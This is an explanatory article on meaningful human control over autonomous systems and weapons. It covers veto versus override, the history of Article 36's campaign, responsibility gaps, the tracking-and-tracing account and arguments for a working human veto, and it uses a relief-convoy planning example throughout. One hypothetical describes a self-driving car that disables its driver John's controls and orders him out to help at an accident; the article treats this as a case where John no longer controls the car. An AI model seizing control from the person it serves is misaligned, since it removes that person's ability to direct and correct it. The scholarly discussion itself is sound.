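# Meaningful Human Control and the Power to Veto AI Proposals

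## What a veto is and where the demand for human control came from

Meaningful human control is the kind and degree of control over a system that ensures humans make its important decisions and someone is answerable for them. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013, in the debate on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention), to demand that people rather than machines decide on the use of force. Nathan Wood (2026) of Hamburg University of Technology points out that writers on medicine, driverless cars and artificial intelligence in general have since adopted it. They agree more on the demand than on what would meet it, and one hard case is a person who can reject a machine's proposals but do nothing else.

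Suppose that a planning system proposes routes for a relief convoy, one at a time, to the officer in charge. She can accept or reject each route, but she cannot amend it or draw her own. The convoy sets off only when she accepts a route, and it can only take routes that the system proposed. Is she in control of where the convoy goes?

In this example, the planning system is the proposer, the person or system that decides which option the human gets to consider. The option set is every course of action open in a situation, whether or not anyone proposes it. A safe back road that the system never proposes is still in the option set, but the officer cannot send the convoy down it.

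### Required approval and override

The officer holds a veto, the power to reject a proposal but not to write or change one. Vetoes come in two forms, which differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Under required approval, nothing happens until the human says yes, and the convoy as described works this way. Under an override, the system goes ahead unless the human says no in time. An engineer could turn required approval into an override with a small software change, so that the trucks leave shortly after a route appears unless the officer stops them. If someone then called her away to the radio, the convoy would set off down a road that no human had looked at, whereas under required approval the aid would arrive late.

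Military writers describe the same arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop", roughly the cycle of picking a target and attacking it. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defines three positions. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. Wood's categories are much the same, though he prefers the term "off the loop" and reserves it for systems that nobody can guide or override after deployment. The officer is therefore in the loop when her approval is required and on the loop when she can override, and she has no veto when she is out of the loop.

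The term "in the loop" covers more than required approval. It applies to an operator who approves a target that a computer has picked, but also to a pilot who finds a target on a video feed and fires by remote control. The loop terms sort systems by whether a human must start the action or can stop it. They leave out who proposes the action, which matters a good deal for the convoy officer.

Putting a human in or on the loop does not guarantee that the human does anything useful. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged the human supervision too limited to make a difference. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots and wanted them to have a human override. Thurnher said such oversight would fail if the operator were merely a "rubber stamp". So by 2012, both an organisation seeking a ban and an officer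 arguing for the weapons accepted that a human could formally hold a veto without exercising any real check.

### How "meaningful" came to stand before "human control"

Officials used the phrase "human control" before anyone added a qualifier such as "meaningful". According to UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, both supporters and opponents of more autonomous weapons had used it, and it appears in the definition of a semi-autonomous system in the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control".

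Article 36, a British campaign group that had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots a year earlier, responded to that assurance in a paper published that April. *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the minister's promise with a doctrine note that the Ministry of Defence had issued in 2011. The note described a system with what this report calls required approval, in which an unmanned aircraft searches an area, reports a possible target to a supervisor and attacks once a human authorises it. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to remove that approval and let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. It said this would be legal as long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

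On a generous reading, a government could claim that its weapons were under human control because some human always sets certain parameters of a mission. If that were enough, a promise of human control would exclude nothing. Article 36 replied that setting parameters is clearly not sufficient by itself, and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

The group listed three kinds of requirements, without claiming that the list was complete. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon and why any specific object "has been suggested as a target". A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. The group also held that humans must control each attack,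 and that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each call for timely consideration of the target and its surroundings.

The list's demand for a positive action rules out a bare override and favours required approval. But the demand to know why an object "has been suggested" implies that someone or something other than the operator may suggest it. None of the requirements obliges the operator to find the target herself. A convoy officer who understood why the system had chosen its route, deliberately approved it and was accountable for the result would seem to satisfy the civilian equivalent of these requirements.

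The group plainly meant to exclude cases where a human merely passes on a machine's decision. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), addressed to diplomats working under the UN treaty on particular kinds of weapon, gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but controls very little. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British members of parliament in a briefing that human control must be more than pressing a button when a computer instructs someone to.

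The phrase spread fast. At the states' expert meeting on autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014, Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) called for a new legal instrument that would make meaningful human control over individual attacks a positive obligation. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), analysts at a Washington think tank, recorded that the idea emerged as a major theme of the meeting. But Moyes (2016), writing for Article 36 as its managing partner, acknowledged in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that different actors had picked up the group's phrase and used it in different ways.

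That same month he and Heather Roff, a researcher in politics at Oxford, tried to state what the demand rests on. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reduced it to two premises:

1. People broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force and operate without any human control whatsoever.
2. A human who simply presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

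The premises exclude only the two extremes. Our convoy officer meets the first premise because she is present. Whether she meets the second depends on how she behaves. If she accepts every route the moment it appears, she is the person with the button. If she studies the map, asks what information the system had about the bridges and sometimes refuses a route, she meets both premises, but we cannot tell from the premises alone whether she controls the convoy.

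Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the policy community still had to work out which form of human control is necessary, and they expected the final boundary to be a political choice. Their proposal names four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. At its most basic, they wrote, human action might consist in starting and stopping processes based on judgment about the context. A veto allows exactly that, but Roff and Moyes offered the elements as working tools and did not suggest that starting and stopping would be enough in every case.

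Wood is blunter about this early work and says Article 36's papers offer only a passing conception of what the control requires. Diplomats in the current treaty talks have moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood thinks reflects the same underlying concern.

### The responsibility gap

The demand for human control also came from a worry about blame that predates the phrase "meaningful human control". If nobody controls what a machine does, it may be unfair to hold anybody responsible for the harm it causes. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap exists when no human can fairly be held responsible for harm caused through a machine.

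Matthias started from the ordinary view that responsibility requires control. An agent is responsible for an action only if he knows the particular facts surrounding it, can freely form a decision, and can choose from "a suitable set of available alternative actions". With a traditional machine, it is fairly easy to say who meets these conditions. The manual specifies what the device will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the device departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

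Matthias used the example of a vehicle on Mars to show how learning machines upset this division. In the simple version, a technician steers the vehicle from Earth by radio. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle drops into a hole. No one would blame the technician, who had too little control. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to judge the terrain ahead. It again falls into a hole, but this time the technician gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered after landing.

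Matthias considered the obvious remedy, having a human check each output, in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He rejected it because the program is meant for places that have no expert, and a clinic with an expert to check every result would not need the machine. This argument does not rule out vetoes in general. The convoy already has an officer, and an organisation may want a planning system for its speed even when a competent human is available. It is harder to answer his broader argument that nobody can properly supervise a machine that has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. A planning system may well have better information about the state of the roads than the officer does. She can also choose only between this route and no movement, and it is not obvious that these two options meet his condition of a suitable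 set of alternatives.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that knowingly bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, and does so for its own reasons. He asked whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns will make choices they could not predict. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it out, as commanders do with artillery shells that may go astray, but if the weapon chooses its own targets, he did not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. The argument applies fully only to machines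 with considerable autonomy, and he granted that existing weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go awry.

Sparrow thought that requiring an operator to approve every decision to use lethal force would solve the problem in the short to medium term. But he doubted that armies would keep to the rule, because combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, radio links are easy to attack, and a force that waits for human approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not.

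Sparrow then raised a difficulty that remains even if armies do keep to it. Fighter pilots were to have displays on which a computer turns raw sensor data into icons marked friend or foe, with a level of threat attached. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the computer to identify the target. Sparrow left open whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong. Almost the same question arises with the convoy. If the officer approves a route because the system marks a bridge as sound, and the bridge gives way, she did consent to the route, but she relied on the system for her belief that the bridge was sound.

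The worry about blame helps explain why "control" alone was not enough. A government can appoint someone to press the button and declare that person accountable. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) object that this may be morally unfair and hard to enforce in court when the person lacked the knowledge, capacity or opportunity that serious responsibility requires. Someone can be present and able to influence part of a process but lack the information or options to influence what matters most in it. They propose a "tracking and tracing" account, under which a system must respond to human moral reasons and its results must be traceable to a human who can answer for them.

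There are three views on the officer's case. The first is that a veto is enough if it works, so an officer with the time, information and freedom to refuse controls where the convoy goes. The second is that approving a machine's proposal is not enough, and that human reasons must also shape which routes the machine proposes. The third, which Wood holds about weapons, is that humans exercise control by setting limits on a system's goals, targets, area, duration and permitted actions before it runs, and that it may then run within those limits with nobody watching.

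## The tracking and tracing account of meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought that policymakers and engineers had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory of what to regulate or build. They used a theory of when people are responsible for their actions to develop two conditions that designers can aim for, and they meant these to apply to cars and care robots as well as weapons.

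They started from a compatibilist theory, which holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if all their actions have ordinary causes, such as genes or upbringing. Other philosophers think responsibility depends on a special human power to decide independently of such causes. They may also have to accept that nobody is responsible for a decision once a machine has made part of it, since machines lack this power. A compatibilist can instead ask which ways of delegating a decision preserve responsibility.

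### Guidance control

The theory comes from a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They argue that a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it. She has guidance control when the process that leads to the action, which they call the mechanism, is her own and responds to reasons.

A mechanism responds to reasons if it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently, and to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic might see someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk, and accept that he ought to help, but stay indoors because of his phobia. The process that keeps him there barely responds to reasons he recognises, so he lacks guidance control over staying in. Potent drugs, brain lesions and coercive threats can excuse people on the same grounds.

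The claim that a mechanism would respond to other reasons describes the mechanism as it is now, much as "fragile" describes a glass even if nobody ever drops it. It does not imply that the person could have brought about the circumstances in which those reasons would exist. The power to bring about one outcome or another is a separate kind of control, which Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control.

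The mechanism must also be the person's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects, and she must base these beliefs appropriately on her evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she is relying on chance, so she cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person's decisions may respond to reasons perfectly well, but he has good grounds to deny that the process behind them is his.

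### Extending the mechanism to machines and institutions

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point to other philosophers who hold that human thinking extends into the body and the tools around it, and propose treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. The mechanism that has to respond to reasons then includes the operators, the software and the interfaces between them. It also includes legal and social rules, because whether someone controls a result depends partly on the duties attached to her position. In the convoy example, the mechanism would include the officer, the planning system, its road data, the drivers and the standing orders of the organisation running the convoy.

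This makes the demand easier to meet in one respect, because the software does not have to understand morality as long as the whole arrangement responds to moral reasons. But a conscientious officer may not be able to make up for the parts of the arrangement that ignore those reasons.

The extension also creates a difficulty for the original theory. It is usually clear whose mechanism produced a decision made in one person's head, but much less clear who could own a mechanism made up of several computers and a few hundred people. The tracing condition is meant to address this problem, while the tracking condition deals with responsiveness to reasons.

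### Tracking

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain what knowledge is. The traditional view defines knowledge as justified true belief, but someone can have good grounds for a belief and be right only by luck.

Suppose a woman is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. While she makes coffee, rain stops play and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final between the same two players. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. The real match resumes and Federer wins it. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but most people would deny that she knew.

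Nozick said that a person knows a proposition P only if four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. If P were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If P were true, the person would believe it.

The woman fails condition 3 because she would have believed in Federer's victory even if he had lost. Condition 4 adds a requirement even when P is true, because it also covers similar situations in which P remains true but other details differ. Both conditions require that the belief would change with the facts, as the mercury in a thermometer does with the temperature.

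Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these conditionals to a military system that tells its user whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children when they were present and not when they were absent. But a system could track every fact about a target and still use those facts in a way no human had reason to want. They therefore require the system's behaviour to track the relevant human moral reasons too. If the people at the site were young men carrying explosives instead of children, a commander's reasons might change, and the system should then behave differently.

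Their full statement of the condition requires a system under meaningful human control to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software separate the human from the effects. They use an image classifier described by the computer scientist Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues to show why a run of good results does not establish that a system meets this condition.

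The classifier was trained on labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and it labelled new photographs correctly. But most of the wolves in the photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to recognise wolves and huskies against any background. More photographs of the same kind could not have exposed the fault, because detecting snow worked as well on them as recognising the animal.

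A planning system for convoys could go wrong in the same way. If most of the safe roads in its records happened to be paved, it could learn to propose paved roads. The officer would then see one good proposal after another until an armed group moved onto a paved road.

No real system responds correctly every time, and the two philosophers accept that someone must set a reliability threshold for each purpose. They expect a hospital robot, for instance, to respond more closely to signs of distress than a shop robot.

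The account also leaves open whose reasons a system must track, as long as they are human reasons. They may be the reasons of a designer, programmer or lawmaker instead of the operator. For example, a driverless car should follow a public authority's traffic rules even if its passenger interprets them differently. The account therefore does not require the convoy officer's own reasons to shape the proposed routes. The planning system might instead track the reasons of the people who wrote the convoy's safety rules.

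The drawback of this flexibility is that somebody must decide which reasons are relevant, and that is a moral decision. Two people can accept the tracking condition and agree on how a car behaves, yet disagree about whether the car meets the condition, because they disagree about which reasons it should respond to.

### Tracing

Philosophers use tracing to explain how someone can be responsible for what she does at a moment when she cannot control herself. The usual example is a drunk driver who causes an accident. At the time of the crash she is too drunk to respond to reasons. But she chose to drink earlier, when she was sober and knew that she would be driving, and her responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person rather than to her.

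Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention another case, which resembles that of someone who can only choose among options set by others. A captain tells a man called Jim to select one prisoner for execution, and says he will have all the prisoners shot if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the dilemma, and not to Jim. If a machine had set the options, responsibility would have to be traced further, to some human behind the machine.

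With autonomous systems, responsibility can trace back to many people. Modern airliners carry collision avoidance systems that steer them away from other aircraft. Pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency, although they can override them. In earlier work, van den Hoven argued that a pilot must check in advance whether her working environment will let her do what she ought to do, or have someone check it for her. If she neglects this and a system later prevents her from avoiding a collision, her responsibility traces back to the missed check. But she also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed in their duty and she did not, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

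The tracing condition requires at least one human among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to have two kinds of understanding:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her answerable for what the system does.

The same person must both understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its effects. Someone who understands the system but thinks others are responsible for its effects has little motive to prevent harm, while someone who accepts responsibility but misjudges the system may not foresee the harm. The main purpose of tracing is to ensure that someone is able and motivated to act before an accident, though it also helps identify whom to blame afterward.

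Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that it is unclear whether that person needs to know only how the system usually behaves or also its inner logic. He discusses the case of Herbert, a manager with the final say on hiring, who rejects an applicant called April because a computer system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women and gives no reasons for its recommendations, but it is accredited, and Herbert justifiably believes that it has no such bias.

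Herbert knows what the system is for and that the decision is his. He can explain why he followed the recommendation, but not why the system made it. Kozlovski concludes that it is hard to hold Herbert directly responsible for the discrimination. If so, a general idea of what a system does is not always enough for tracing. An explanation of each recommendation would often help, although Santoni de Sio has since argued that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

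### What the two conditions imply for weapons

Being in the loop is not enough for control. A person may lack the information or options she needs. She may also contribute deliberately and substantially to what happens and still lack control, because she cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or does not appreciate what the system can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics of autonomous weapons that the robots of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons. International law requires attackers to consider military necessity, distinguish combatants from civilians and keep harm to civilians proportionate. A robot would also have to tell ordinary civilians from those who appear to be taking part in armed resistance, in places where conditions change quickly. They concluded that a robot free to start an attack unsupervised in such a place would not be under meaningful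 human control.

Peter Asaro, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, had argued that a human must approve every attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda had replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy a weapon. The two philosophers sided with Roorda on this point. In their view, control in the moral sense does not require a person to be close to the effects in space or time, and technology may stand between the person and the effects.

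But they thought Roorda too confident that existing procedures would suffice. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, had listed what a general would need to assess before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could take control of it. A commander who is ordered to consider all this may still be unable to do so. She may also come to feel less responsible for her decisions as she relies more on computers.

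A responsibility gap can therefore open even when everyone means well and someone knows the weapon's limits. Suppose the programmers understand those limits but assume commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Tracing requires at least one person to have both kinds of understanding, and here no one does, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

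Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a different verdict on a commander who deliberately breaks the law. She knows her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, uses it anyway to gain a military advantage, and succeeds. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons and to the features of the environment that matter to her plan. She is clearly culpable for the attack. On their view, meaningful human control guarantees that a system remains connected in the right way to humans who can answer for it, but not that the system does anything good.

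They present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control but do not claim that the two are jointly sufficient. A system that meets both might therefore still not be under such control. Yet they seem to treat the conditions as sufficient when they judge the unlawful commander to be in control because her weapon meets both. Their conclusion is easier to defend on the simpler ground that she attacked deliberately and understood the weapon she was using.

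### Reasons near to an action and far from it

The tracking condition requires engineers to make a system respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but it gives them no way to sort those reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worried that designers would sort them arbitrarily. They proposed a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does.

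A driver's intention to brake or turn right is at the near end of the scale. Her plan to drive home is further away, and traffic law and the values of her society are further still. Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action, while distant reasons influence it through nearer ones. A plan to get home, for example, affects the car through a series of turns and changes of speed. The scale also helps identify who might be in control, since drivers typically hold the nearer reasons and governments the more distant ones. The order of the reasons matters, not the length of any delay. A vehicle on Mars may respond to a steering command from Earth about 14 minutes late, but the intention behind that command is still the nearest reason.

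Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the scale to examine a fatal 2016 crash. A Tesla was driving on its "autopilot" when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The driver had to stay alert and take over when necessary, and the company argued in its defence that he had not been monitoring the car properly.

If only near reasons count, the car was under the driver's control, because it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention because it did not detect the lorry. It also did not detect that he was unready to take over, so it could not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. The car therefore tracked his near reasons but not a more distant one that mattered far more to him.

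On the tracking and tracing account, more automation can increase human control, because control is defined by what a system responds to rather than by how much a person does. A car that notices an inattentive driver and stops safely does more by itself, but it also responds to more of the driver's reasons.

To show how a designer might use the scale, they gave a simple algorithm with two rules:

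1. Respond to a nearer reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that rule 1 allows.

In one of two fictional cases, Lucy chooses to drive herself home through thick fog. The car lets her steer until a wreck appears in her lane, then swerves around it. Her immediate intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely, and the plan takes priority. In the other case, John's car approaches an accident and begins to pull over. John knows he has a duty to help but wants to go home, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables his controls, stops and tells him to get out and help. Under rule 1, the legal duty to rescue takes priority over his plan.

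It would be strange to say that John controls this car. If any humans control it at the accident, they are the lawmakers and designers whose reasons it follows. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist that cars should behave this way, and they note that other rules could give more weight to individual freedom. The scale shows a designer which reasons are nearer and which are further away, but not which deserve priority, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

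Kozlovski also argues that reasons do not always settle what to do. When someone chooses between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, neither may be better, yet it would be wrong to call them exactly equal. He objects that giving every reason a "proximity value" would require a unit of measurement that may not exist. The scale's inventors did not need such a unit, since they cared only about the relative position of reasons. But the difficulty remains, because their two rules do not cover conflicts between reasons at the same distance. For example, one road might bring the convoy's medicine to its patients sooner, while another keeps the trucks away from a crowded village. Both reasons may have the same place on the scale, and more computing power would not necessarily reveal a best route.

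Engineers applying the account face this problem. In the propositions accompanying the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) states that designers need ways to identify the relevant people and quantify the reasons behind their actions. Kozlovski doubts that this is always possible. Suryana also describes meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not an end-state. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had moved in that direction when they recast tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

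### What people want and what they have reason to do

The word "reason" is ambiguous, and Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the ambiguity affects what engineers should build. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On a common view, it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet, so she has a motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it.

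Motivating and normative reasons can differ anywhere on the proximity scale, since people make mistakes about long-term plans as well as immediate actions. In the convoy example, the officer may want to take a road because she believes its bridge is sound. If the bridge is cracked, a system that tracks her motivating reasons will favour the road, while one that tracks normative reasons will avoid it.

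Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had described reasons mostly as intentions and plans, which are states of mind. Veluwenkamp objects that this does not fit the theory of responsibility on which the account depends. A drug addict with an irresistible craving, for example, desires the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her, so she acts on a motivating reason. But she cannot respond to normative reasons, which here are the facts that count in favour of stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for guidance control, she would have it, and the theory could not explain why we excuse her. Veluwenkamp concludes that an autonomous system should track normative reasons.

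Kozlovski doubts that this is always right. Suppose a gambling addict tells a driverless car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The normative reasons count heavily against the trip, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. A defender of the normative reading could reply that a person's right to run his own life is itself a normative reason to obey him. That seems fair, but designers would then have to decide when this right outweighs the harm. Kozlovski also discusses a proposal to specify beforehand which moral considerations a car should take into account, and to leave out the choice of destination.

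The normative reading also creates a problem about responsibility. Supporters of the account have suggested that we can identify who controls a system, and so who is responsible for it, by asking whose reasons it tracks. Veluwenkamp points out that many moral theories do not distinguish one person's reasons from another's. According to classical utilitarianism, for instance, everyone has the same moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. If a fact gives the operator of a car a reason to slow down, it gives the designer the same reason. The car then cannot track the operator's reasons separately from the designer's, so we cannot use tracking to determine which of them is responsible.

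Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters of the account could reject every moral theory on which all reasons are shared, but many philosophers hold such theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would then lose the support of the theory of guidance control. Veluwenkamp prefers the third solution, which gives the two conditions separate roles. Tracking would require a system to respond to the right reasons and the relevant facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

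This proposal would change the verdict on the unlawful commander, a case that Veluwenkamp does not discuss. Her weapon would fail the tracking condition because it responds to her desire for a military advantage but not to the facts that count against the attack. She would still be responsible through tracing, because she understands what the weapon can do and knows that she must answer for it.

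## The case that a working veto is enough

The tracking condition can be met even if a convoy officer draws no routes herself. Those who think her veto is enough make the stronger claim that she controls the convoy as long as the trucks never take a road against her judgment, and that it matters little who proposed the road.

If the officer must approve each route before the trucks take it, they will not take one she judges wrong. She does not need to know every road in the district to have this protection. A badly designed system can waste her time with poor proposals, but it cannot send the trucks down a road she recognises as dangerous.

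The veto protects only against proposals she judges to be wrong. If she believes a cracked bridge is sound, she will approve the route and the trucks will cross it. Defenders of the veto can fairly reply that she would have made the same mistake if she had drawn the route herself from the same map.

Defenders of the veto have a harder time answering the objection that it can only block proposals. The officer can keep the convoy off any road, but she cannot send it down a safe back road that the system never proposes. Defenders can accept this loss if they think doing wrong is worse than missing an opportunity to do good. That view is more plausible for air strikes than for aid, because people may also die if the trucks stay in the depot.

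### Refusal as what a human adds

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the international law scholars Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. They still object to these weapons because a human would have the freedom to refuse.

The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. A weapon that attacked every target it lawfully could would therefore use all the force the law allows, whereas soldiers sometimes hold back. George Orwell described doing so in his memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, and Orwell did not shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands.

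Other writers have used such stories to argue that war needs human compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky see merit in this, but they note that soldiers also feel anger and can be cruel. They base their own argument on the soldier's ability to choose. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim, and as long as he can, the person in his sights can hope to live. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this possibility of being spared as part of human dignity.

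A veto seems to provide the control Shany and Shereshevsky ask for, which is a human in or on the loop who can intervene in the actual targeting decision. They apply the same reasoning to decision-support systems, which recommend targets for a human to approve or reject. Critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that an operator who trusts the machine's view that a target is lawful can still decide not to attack it. They add that soldiers often act under heavy pressure from comrades and superiors, and we still consider them free enough to bear criminal responsibility.

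Their argument supports the claim that refusal has value of its own and that someone who can only approve or reject can provide it. It does not show that a veto is enough for everything people want from human control. They set aside who answers for violations and treat the accuracy of decision-support systems as a separate and serious concern. They also accept that autonomous weapons might be justified if such weapons greatly reduced suffering, and that the argument would weaken if a machine could hold fire as humans sometimes do.

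They also value "the real possibility" that a soldier will depart from his role, which is in tension with requiring only that the operator have a formal ability to override the machine. If an operator has approved every target within seconds for a year, the next person on her screen has little reason to hope that she will spare him. Those who defend a working veto therefore have to require more than a formal ability.

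The form of the veto also matters. Orwell spared the man by doing nothing. An operator who hesitated would also spare him if her approval were required, but if she had only an override, he would die unless she acted in time. Shany and Shereshevsky count both arrangements as human control, although only required approval makes restraint the default.

Their argument is harder to apply to the convoy, because an officer who refuses a route may leave patients without medicine, whereas refusing an attack leaves a person alive. She might also want, out of compassion, to send the trucks to a village the system left out, but she cannot do that with a veto alone.

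### The cost of drafting every option

Another argument for the veto is that making humans draft every option would be slow and wasteful. Miller (2025) gives the example of a search for enemy soldiers in a camouflaged vehicle in a large forest. He assumes that software would find the vehicle much more efficiently than people could. A human analyst then studies close-up images to verify that the people in it are enemy combatants, and the commander decides whether to attack. If a human had to find each vehicle first, the army would lose most of the benefit of the software.

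Miller assumes this without giving measurements, but it is plausible for many tasks. Checking a proposal is often easier than coming up with one. A planning system might compare several hundred routes against the latest bridge reports while the officer sketches a single route and overlooks a report. If the system's route crosses six bridges, she can check those six and ignore the rest of the district. She would learn whether the route is safe enough, though not whether it is the best available.

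The work of drafting is a good reason to let machines make proposals, but it doesn't justify denying the officer any power to change them. The system could propose a complete route and let her move one stretch of it, which would take extra time only if she did.

### When a human can only override

Sometimes there is not even time for required approval. Miller rejects weapons that nobody can stop once someone has activated them, and he prefers required approval wherever it is workable in the fight at hand. But he assumes that in some kinds of combat only a weapon with an override will do. Humans must then jointly decide beforehand what the weapon may attack, and commanders must jointly decide to deploy it. He describes three situations in which its use might be acceptable:

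1. **Delayed attack.** The weapon selects a target and waits before firing. On every occasion, the people in charge have enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable moral judgment about whether to stop it.
2. **Mass attack.** So many attackers arrive that no human operator could deal with them one by one. People can still stop the weapon at any time, above all just before it begins to fire. Miller's example is a warship defending itself against a squadron of aircraft at sea, with no civilians present.
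3. **Lone attacker.** A single attacker arrives too fast for anyone to make an informed judgment. The weapon is likely to harm civilians nearby, but the attacker would kill far more. Miller's example is a suicide bomber about to deliver a massively destructive bomb to a city.

He calls the mass attack and the lone attacker moral dilemmas. The warship might, for example, fire on an ally's aircraft by mistake. Whether the weapon is justified depends on the stakes and the likely outcomes. He rules out such weapons for peacetime law enforcement and, generally, anywhere outside a theatre of war.

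Miller also considers weapons that learn, and so become less predictable. He thinks they can remain under meaningful human control if the risk is low enough. It may be low if the weapon cannot learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates far from civilians.

The operator has a working veto over each use of force only in the delayed attack. In the mass attack, she can veto the engagement as a whole, which is less than the control over individual attacks that Article 36 demanded. In the case of the lone attacker, she has a stop button but no reliable way to tell whether she should press it. If that weapon is acceptable, it is because the bomb would do far more harm and commanders accepted the risk in advance. A weapon can therefore be permissible even if the operator's veto does not work, but its being permissible does not show that she controls it.

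### What makes a veto work

Miller's requirements for people who control weapons also help explain what the convoy officer needs. Her veto works only if she has the information, time, competence and freedom to refuse, her refusal takes effect, and the result of refusing is tolerable.

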